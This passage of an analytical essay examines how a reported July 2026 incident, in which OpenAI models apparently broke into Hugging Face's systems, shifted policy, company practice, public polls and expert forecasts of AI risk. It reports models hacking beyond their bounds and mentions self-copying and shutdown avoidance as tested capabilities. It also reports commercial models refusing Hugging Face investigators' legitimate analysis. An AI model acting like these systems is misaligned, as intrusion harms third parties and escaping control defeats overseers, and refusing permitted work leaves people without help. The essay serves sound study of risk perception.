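OpenAI probably didn't stage the incident for publicity, though people who remember GPT-2 might suspect it did. Its announcement described its models' hacking skills as state of the art and invited security teams to apply for access to them. But Hugging Face had found the intruder and contacted law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, which would have been hard to stage. Executives at other AI companies also wanted more details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, which a company seeking attention for its product would probably have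 answered.

Each company drew a lesson that suited its business. OpenAI concluded that defenders need powerful models like its own, while Delangue concluded that AI safety needs openness, which is central to Hugging Face's business. But Hugging Face also had a concrete complaint about excessive caution. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but it shows that a precaution against one kind of harm can slow the response to another.

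### From a bill in July to deadlines in December

The July incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. It was sudden, it revealed that harm was possible, and policymakers and the public learned at the same time who was responsible. The political reaction began within two days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |
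| 23 July | Legislators propose a "kill-switch" bill, on ways to shut AI systems down |
| September | Senate inquiries begin, and Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| End of September | A hearing and a lawsuit follow |
| 29 September | AI companies sign an accord at the White House |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines under the accord |

A bill that appears two days after an admission was probably in preparation before it. If so, the incident gave its sponsors an opportunity to act on views they already held, as thalidomide did for Senator Kefauver. The inquiries and the hearing are also weak evidence of changed attitudes to risk, because they require little of a senator. In late September, Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that calls for federal action had so far produced little, and the House of Representatives was in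 recess until November.

Before the accord, Donald Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). After meeting technology leaders on 29 September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The agreement is officially named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), and its commitments are voluntary.

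Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump may have agreed to all this without changing his mind about the danger, since the public wanted action and the companies were willing. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can abandon it without a repeal. It could still outlast the alarm if the auditors become a normal part of the business, as the nuclear industry's own inspectors did after Three Mile Island.

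So far, slow progress in Congress is weak evidence about whether the incident will lead to a law. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress didn't pass the Oil Pollution Act until the next year.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI first imposed strict controls on its infrastructure. These slowed its research, which the company said it accepted while it fixed the faults. It also shut down and encrypted the prototype, which it had never meant to release, and restricted researchers' access to it. It engaged METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to assess what the models had done and publish their findings.

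Some later changes look more permanent. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists tighter network protections, regular automated security tests, and closer monitoring, including of the reasoning models write out before they act. It also describes changes to model training and a centralised process for handling incidents. These measures address both the barrier and the models' behaviour. They are changes to the company's rules, but it could have adopted them all without its executives becoming less willing to take risks.

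Hugging Face also tightened its defences. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts to reach staff within minutes any day of the week.

The Amsterdam lenders who only read about the near miss of 1772 did not become more careful, but AI companies may be reacting more strongly to a rival's trouble. In mid-September the Express Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body. By then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But they could have been responding to the July incident, to what they knew of their own unreleased models, or to the prospect of stricter rules from Congress.

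Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and by December OpenAI's best public model was GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. With their safeguards off, both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, had never succeeded.

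An executive can want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because customers would move to a competitor. Executives may therefore have become more cautious after the incident even though releases continued, but any new caution was too weak to outweigh competition, much as the caution that followed Tay gave way after ChatGPT. Whether the companies were complacent depends on how much their safeguards improved over the same months, which a test with the safeguards off can't measure.

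#### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

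Resigning means giving up a job, so it is better evidence of a strong belief than a survey answer is. But it is poor evidence that the belief has changed, because someone who resigns in September may have been worried for years. Coxon also worked for a different company from the one whose models escaped.

Resignations can change a company's risk attitude even if no individual's attitude changes. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If the most worried employees follow that advice, a later survey of the remaining staff will show less worry on average. Researchers could mistake this for fading fear unless they also survey the people who left.

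### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans know of the July incident only from the news, so national polls mostly measure the effect of hearing about it rather than living through it.

A small, repeated survey shows the biggest recent rise in concern. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes how the organisation asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. The question doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't prompt that answer. The proportion rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

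The Observatory recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. It admits that some participants did not take every question seriously, and it puts little weight on the 34% itself. The increase from 24% to 34% is more informative. If each round had 300 participants, that increase is larger than chance would usually produce, though the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The previous 9-point rise in awareness took twenty months.

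Larger polls on more general questions found that concern about AI had risen before July and changed little over the summer. In April 2025, 44% of Americans said in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 the share was 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in the next round, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, after the break-in and the resignation at Anthropic.

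The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reported surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. Of these, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking the question in March, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the rise since August could be due to chance.

Two other series are useful for comparison. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) measures whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports how many people are confident that AI will act in the public interest.

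| Answer | Series | Earlier round | Later round | July incident between them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names AI as a possible cause of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, 2026 | Probably |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
| AI has a negative effect on society | Lange | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | No, both came after it |
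| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | No, both came before it |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers University | About 46%, late 2024 | 46%, August 2026 | Yes |

The series are consistent with one another. A break-in by AI agents is evidence about whether AI can escape human control, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI will help someone at work or with their homework. People who became more worried about extinction but no more worried about their daily lives were reacting sensibly.

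#### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters asked many new questions in September, so arranging the answers by date does not establish a trend. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Anadolu Agency describes a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September in which 37% called the risk that AI would destroy humanity "significant" or "almost certain". ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October and found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

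Each poll asked a different question with different answer choices, and the first covered only registered voters. These differences alone may explain why fear appears to rise sharply after July and then ease.

Support for pausing AI development depends on the answers a poll offers. When *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who pick a pause in a two-way choice probably want something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a complete stop.

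Support for slowing down was similar on other questions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. None of these questions has published results from before July, so the polls don't show how much support the incident added.

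*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The article appeared in November, but four of the surveys ended before OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into another company, so Americans already leaned negative before that admission.

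### Democrats and Republicans moved apart

National averages can hide different trends among political groups. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

If a frightening event alone had caused the increase, it should have frightened conservatives at least a little. Rutgers found the same kind of partisan reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, though overall confidence had barely changed.

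Politics is the most likely cause. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made AI development a priority, so people's views on AI came to depend partly on their views of him. The gap had also opened before the July incident. By March 2026, a YouGov survey had found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That question did not mention AI, so its results can't be used to measure how much the gap widened afterwards.

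Party affiliation may also affect what people learn from an incident. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both groups had heard much the same news. If these differences last, a researcher in 2040 may find that people who were young Democrats in 2026 are unusually wary of AI and attribute this to the incidents, even though party loyalty was the main cause.

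The parties differ much less on what the government should do. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A legislator from either party who followed the voters could therefore support an AI safety bill.

### Whether concern is already fading

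In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem typically rises and falls. At first, experts know about the problem but most people ignore it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, and the public turns to another issue. The problem then gets only occasional attention, though organisations founded during the alarm may continue their work.

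AI in 2026 has some features of the alarmed stage. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Few of them have yet lost anything because of slower development, so the poll is only a light test of their support. On Downs's account, support should weaken if people come to believe that safety rules are delaying a medicine or costing them money.

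Downs's cycle concerns attention, which can fall while worry stays the same. In Jain's poll from before the incident, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought it was likely to cause extinction. Almost all the voters who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Asking voters to name their most important issues every few months would be a better test of the cycle than asking how concerned they are about AI.

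Pew's figures suggest that worry about AI doesn't fade quickly. The share of respondents more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. However, millions of people kept using and reading about ChatGPT, while the July break-in was over within days. Worry about a single event may fade more easily because nothing in daily life reminds people of it.

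No repeated poll question yet shows whether concern fell after September. The ABC News poll ended on 13 October, but its question about AI's effect on society was new. In that poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, compared with 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier. The gap does not indicate a surge in hostility, because hardly anyone gave a neutral answer to the ABC question, while half the respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or did not answer.

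### Separating July from the rest of the year

Even a clear rise in concern between two polls would not show that the July incident caused it, because 2026 was full of alarming news about AI. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into one of the UK AI Security Institute's test networks. An export directive followed in June. The Observatory's last two surveys may have been taken before and after both of these events and the July incident. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer" and the resulting media attention all contributed to the rise, but its survey can't separate their effects.

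Coxon's resignation further complicates the September polls. Another Anthropic scientist then publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls. Someone who told a pollster in mid-September that AI might destroy humanity could have been thinking about any of these events.

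Polls from August give a clearer picture of the break-in's effect, because they came after it but before the resignation. Rutgers found overall confidence in AI almost unchanged in August from late 2024, which suggests that the events of July had little immediate effect on it. But confidence could have risen and then fallen in the nearly two years between those polls. The August round of the Reuters/Ipsos poll is closer to the event, and the small increase between August and September may reflect the resignation, the calls for a slowdown or chance variation.

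The effect of the incidents on people's attitudes is hardest to separate from the effect of rising AI capability. The models escaped because they had become capable enough to do so, and the same capability let AI take jobs and solve problems, and led to other frightening headlines. A person who became more worried in 2026 may have learned from the trend rather than from the incident. For a forecaster, the trend would usually be the better reason to worry more, since it contains far more information than one event.

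More specific poll questions would help show whether incidents change attitudes. In the ABC News poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, a larger share than for job losses or any other danger the poll reported. Hacking is what OpenAI's models did in July. If pollsters had asked the same questions in June, a larger rise in fear of hacking than in fear of unemployment would have been good evidence that the incident affected opinion. Because there was no earlier poll to compare with, it is possible that people had always found hacking the most believable danger.

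### From months to decades

Quinnipiac's polling would have detected a large, immediate change in how Americans expect AI to affect their daily lives after the July incident, and it found none. The incident may have made extinction come to mind more readily, but a few months of polls can't show whether that effect will last until 2036 or disappear by next summer.

In the October ABC News poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Both the declining weights and the impressionable-years hypothesis predict such a gap soon after an incident, so it favours neither. The gap may not come from the incident, because Pew had found that young adults' concern was rising before July, along with worry about jobs.

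A national poll of 2,000 adults will probably include none of the people most likely to show a lasting experience effect, such as the OpenAI staff who discovered what their models had done and the Hugging Face employees who worked around the clock to remove the intruder. Their attitudes could change for life without changing the national results, and some of them may later run companies or write regulations.

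The best baselines for public opinion are the surveys that finished before OpenAI's admission. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July for one of the five polls in Roser's comparison. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before the survey ended, so most of the answers probably came before the news. Repeating the questions with the same people would show who changed their minds, although not why. Pew's latest round is also a useful baseline, but its question is broad. If 52% of Americans are still more concerned than excited in June 2027, that won't be evidence of a lasting effect, because the figure was already 52% three weeks before anyone knew about the incident.

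## Surveys and forecasts by AI experts: whether events move their estimates

National polls reach almost none of the people who build AI or study its dangers, but surveys of AI researchers do reach them. One series of these surveys has repeated its main questions since 2016. Its published results predate the incidents of 2026, but they cover an earlier shock, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which the American public became much more worried about AI.

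### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They received 738 responses in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. They asked respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, assuming this eventually happened, how likely it was to turn out well or badly for humanity.

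| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which every occupation has a 50% chance of being fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |

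The date by which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task moved only one year earlier in the six years before 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. But their typical estimate of the danger from AI didn't rise, and fewer of them gave a high estimate.

The steady median is only weak evidence that researchers' views stayed the same. The question assumed that such machines would exist at some point, so a researcher who now expected them sooner had no need to change their answer. People also like round numbers, so someone whose private estimate rose from 5% to 6% would probably have written 5% both times.

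The drop from 48% to 38% is too large to be chance with samples of this size. It could reflect who answered, since the two surveys questioned different people and the second covered six conferences and journals instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added ones held similar views. Or a year of using chatbots that were helpful and made silly mistakes may have reassured some people. ChatGPT's release was startling, but it was a product launch rather than an accident, so the drop is weak evidence of how researchers react to harm.

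The share of researchers who thought society should prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70% in 2023. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, and no single event explains it.

Senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome was. Their estimates might have differed if the AI winters had permanently changed the people who worked through them, although the winters led people to doubt that AI would arrive rather than that it would be safe.

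The 2024 edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates probably kept moving closer. An edition fielded in 2027 with the same questions would be the first in the series after the July incident.

### Why experts seem to give 5%, 25% and 3%

Other surveys of experts give very different results. In February 2026, before a conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry.

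These figures don't establish that researchers became less worried between 2023 and 2026, or that safety leaders became alarmed. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their 4,260 respondents had answered in June and July 2024. The safety leaders had chosen to work on this danger long before anyone asked for their estimates.

The 25% is mainly a result of selection. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and are even less likely to be invited to a conference about it. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The wording also left room for disagreement. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

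The 3% reflects what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about false information, which is nearly certain to do some harm. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for a single worry in their own words and sorted the answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, so no worry was common. They also counted "alignment and control", "disempowerment", "advanced AI" and unspecified "safety" separately from existential risk. Because some answers fell into more than one category, all five together make up at most 12%, which is still a small minority but four times the 3%.

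The two large surveys also differed in how respondents were recruited. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written AI-related preprints, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts, which runs the older series, paid respondents, and 15% of those it contacted in 2023 took part.

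AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds fairly well to the objection that a survey about the future of AI may attract people who fear it. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Researchers who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought also gave a median of 5%. But an estimate from someone who has barely thought about the subject is close to a guess, so new evidence should move it easily.

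O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that every decision about AI policy rests on somebody's guess, so it is better to collect them openly. Both kinds of question would measure change if somebody repeated them. If a terrible accident doubled the share of researchers who name existential risk first, that would be worth knowing even if one doubts the 5% figure.

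Small differences in how a survey result is worded can mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as though it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

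### A panel that can ask the same people again

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is the best existing tool for detecting whether an incident changes experts' minds. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Many stay on the panel, so researchers can follow the same people over time.

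In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time. The question asked members to predict how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both in this wave and nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

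Some participants changed their answers by much more than these small averages. Over nine months, about three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, but 15% moved up by more than one point and 11% moved down by more than one point. These larger changes mostly cancelled out in the average. An incident could similarly alarm some experts and reassure others while barely changing the average, and only a survey that questions the same people repeatedly would detect this.

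The question was about AI's importance, which could be good or bad, so it doesn't measure fear, but it gives a rough idea of how much experts' answers drift in an ordinary period.

#### The baseline from before July

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and ended about six weeks before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

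Experts thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the chance that it ever happens gives overall chances of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, though combining medians this way is inexact. By their own estimates, many of today's experts should expect to see a serious AI accident during their careers.

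Someone who already expected a disaster has less to learn from it than someone who thought it unlikely. Because experts considered such events more likely than the public did, the same accident should change their estimates less, so experts who stay calm after it aren't necessarily being complacent.

The July break-in fell far short of the threshold, since nobody died and the known damage was small. It could still be relevant, because forecasters named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the most likely sources of a major event. If experts learn from incidents the way investors learn from bad returns, the break-in should have raised their estimates for cyberattacks but not for, say, transport accidents.

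The panel's risk estimates also depend strongly on how fast they expect AI to progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who became convinced during 2026 that progress was rapid could therefore raise their estimate fivefold without being influenced by any incident.

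A repeat of the harm question would have to allow for this. Asking panellists again how likely rapid progress is, and comparing their estimates of harm within each scenario, would help. If their estimate of harm under rapid progress rose after July, faster progress alone couldn't explain the rise. The repeat would also reflect the effects of the American export directive of 12 June, which suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models two days after the wave closed. The Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in its next wave instead of repeating the harm question.

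### Letters, statements and a new survey

Without a repeated survey, much of the evidence on experts' reactions to July comes from people who chose to speak. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on 29 July that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had called for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development. The report appeared eight days after OpenAI's admission, but the timing doesn't show that the admission prompted the letter. A letter with that many signatures usually takes longer than a week to prepare, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would have signed in May.

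Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. The word "now" suggests he had changed his mind, which could have been a response to the July incident, to new models or to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

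The clearest recent case of experts revising their estimates followed a report rather than an accident. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how several well-known forecasters then shortened their timelines. Christiano said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Others remained sceptical. The forecasters who updated did so on evidence about a trend, without having to experience an incident. Ideally experts would do this, but the case may not be representative, because people who publish their timelines are unusually practised at revising them and Mowshowitz naturally covers those who changed their estimates.

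*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is work on the most capable systems. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues preferred slower progress. The increase may reflect a real shift in opinion, but the 2023 question asked which of five speeds, including the current one, would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may also want to slow the most advanced systems while wanting AI as a whole to progress quickly.

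### Forecasters who said in advance what would change their minds

Researchers can ask people how they would react to an event before it happens. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI: 11 experts who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks in spring 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

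The debate hardly brought the concerned group and the sceptics closer together. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so ignorance of the other side doesn't explain the continued disagreement well.

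The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments did not move the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress went by without one. But the participants' forecasts implied that one of the best short-term cruxes would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

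Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. This is sensible if the peers have thought carefully about new evidence, but if they are only reacting to one another, alarm could spread without new evidence, as it did over Love Canal.

#### How a warning shot could lower an estimate

A sceptic's estimate should rise after a series of increasingly serious AI accidents. Oddly, a worried person's estimate could fall. Bayes' rule shows how:

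P(catastrophe | warnings) = P(warnings | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(warnings)

Suppose a worried forecaster starts with a 20% estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The forecaster thinks that in the worst futures, AI becomes dangerous suddenly or hides its intentions, so nobody gets a warning. Warnings also give governments and companies a reason to act in time. The forecaster might therefore expect escalating warning shots in 30% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 40% of those that don't. If the warnings arrive, the estimate falls to 0.06/0.38, or about 16%. If they don't, it rises to about 23%.

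A sceptic might start at 0.12% and also expect warnings in 30% of catastrophic futures, but in only 3% of safe ones. Seeing warnings would raise this person's estimate tenfold, to about 1.2%. The same accidents would therefore lower the worried person's estimate and raise the sceptic's, bringing the two closer together. These likelihoods are invented, and a worried person who expects no useful response to warnings would reach a different estimate.

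This reasoning applies more to accidents that provoke a response than to laboratory test results. A test that finds dangerous capabilities is mainly evidence about AI, so the absence of such findings is reassuring, whereas a public accident also changes what people do about AI. The panel's forecasters disagreed on this point in the ninth wave, when some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

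Ten years without an incident would not reassure a worried person who reasons this way. If that person became calmer after an accident, an observer could easily mistake the calm for complacency.

#### Why predicted and real reactions may differ

A forecaster who says "this event would move me from 20% to 16%" has to imagine the event without knowing its details. The worried forecaster above expected a strong response, and might end up above 20% if the event led only to voluntary commitments. Two people could disagree about whether the July break-in was a warning shot, even if they had agreed beforehand on what a warning shot would mean. Several cruxes may also come true together, and the Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how participants would react to a combination.

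People may also predict their own reactions poorly. In the Amsterdam loan market, lenders who had read about the near miss of 1772 behaved differently from those who had been through it. If asked beforehand, both groups would probably have given similar answers about how such an event would affect their lending. A conditional forecast covers what someone would learn from the facts, but not any experience effect.

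That limitation could be useful. If a researcher predicts that a certain accident would raise their estimate from 5% to 8%, and the accident raises it to 20%, the extra 12 points might come from information the question left out or from the experience of the accident itself. Comparing researchers who worked on the accident with others who had made the same prediction but only read the report would help distinguish these explanations. The 22 participants are too few for this comparison, but LEAP has enough members to try it.

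### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Members of national legislatures seldom answer academic surveys, so the best comparison covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang, 2025) reports surveys of American local policymakers conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Majorities supported government oversight of AI. Democrats favoured regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republicans' views changed most, moving to majority support between the two waves.

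Officials thus seem to have changed their views, while AI researchers' median estimate of disaster stayed the same. The two groups answered different questions, though, and an official can want regulation because of privacy or jobs rather than disaster. Some difference is still reasonable, because many of the officials said they felt poorly informed about AI, while a researcher who had followed language models for years had less to learn from ChatGPT about what they might do to society.

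Poorly informed officials could also easily reverse their views. Republican politics on AI changed again after Trump returned to office, and a local official who had come to favour regulation in 2023 might have stopped supporting it without any new evidence about AI's risks. A third wave of the survey would show whether the shift lasted.

### Who will still remember 2026

An experience can affect an institution's decisions only while the people who had it, or people they have taught, still work there. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research. He had put the total at about 400 in 2022. These rough counts imply growth of about 40% a year. At that rate, half the field would have less than about two years' experience even if nobody left.

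Fast growth dilutes memory more than turnover does. If a field grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction q of its members leave, the share of its workforce n years later who were already there at the start is:

((1 − q) / (1 + g))^n

| Growth a year | Members leaving each year | Share of the 2036 workforce who were there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| None | 10% | 35% |

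The departure rate of 10% is a guess.

Even if July 2026 changed every current safety researcher for life, they would be a small minority of the field within a decade unless its growth slowed sharply. But they would be its most senior members, who choose what to study and whom to hire. Some people will also enter AI safety because of what happened in 2026, which would make the field more worried on average. If people count experience from the start of a career, as the household formula might suggest, those recruits would react most strongly to the next few years and forget those years fastest.

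Congress changes more slowly. When it convened in January 2025, the median age was about 58 in the House, where members had served roughly nine years on average, and 65 in the Senate, where they had served roughly eleven. The impressionable-years hypothesis implies that by 2026 most members were decades past the age when events would have shaped their attitudes most. The aides who draft their bills are often in their twenties, but many leave after a few years.

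The agencies that deal most directly with advanced AI are too new to have long-serving staff. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. Almost everyone there was in their first few years on the job in 2026, and the procedures they write now could remain in use after they leave. In Congress the effect may take much longer to appear, because a representative who is 58 in 2060 is about 24 today.

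## Ways to learn from incidents without depending on a single one

The lessons today's AI safety researchers learned from the incidents of 2026 will reach their successors only if someone writes them down, teaches them or turns them into procedures. Many people in the field look instead to the next warning shot, which they think could finally push governments to act.

### The dispute over waiting for a warning shot

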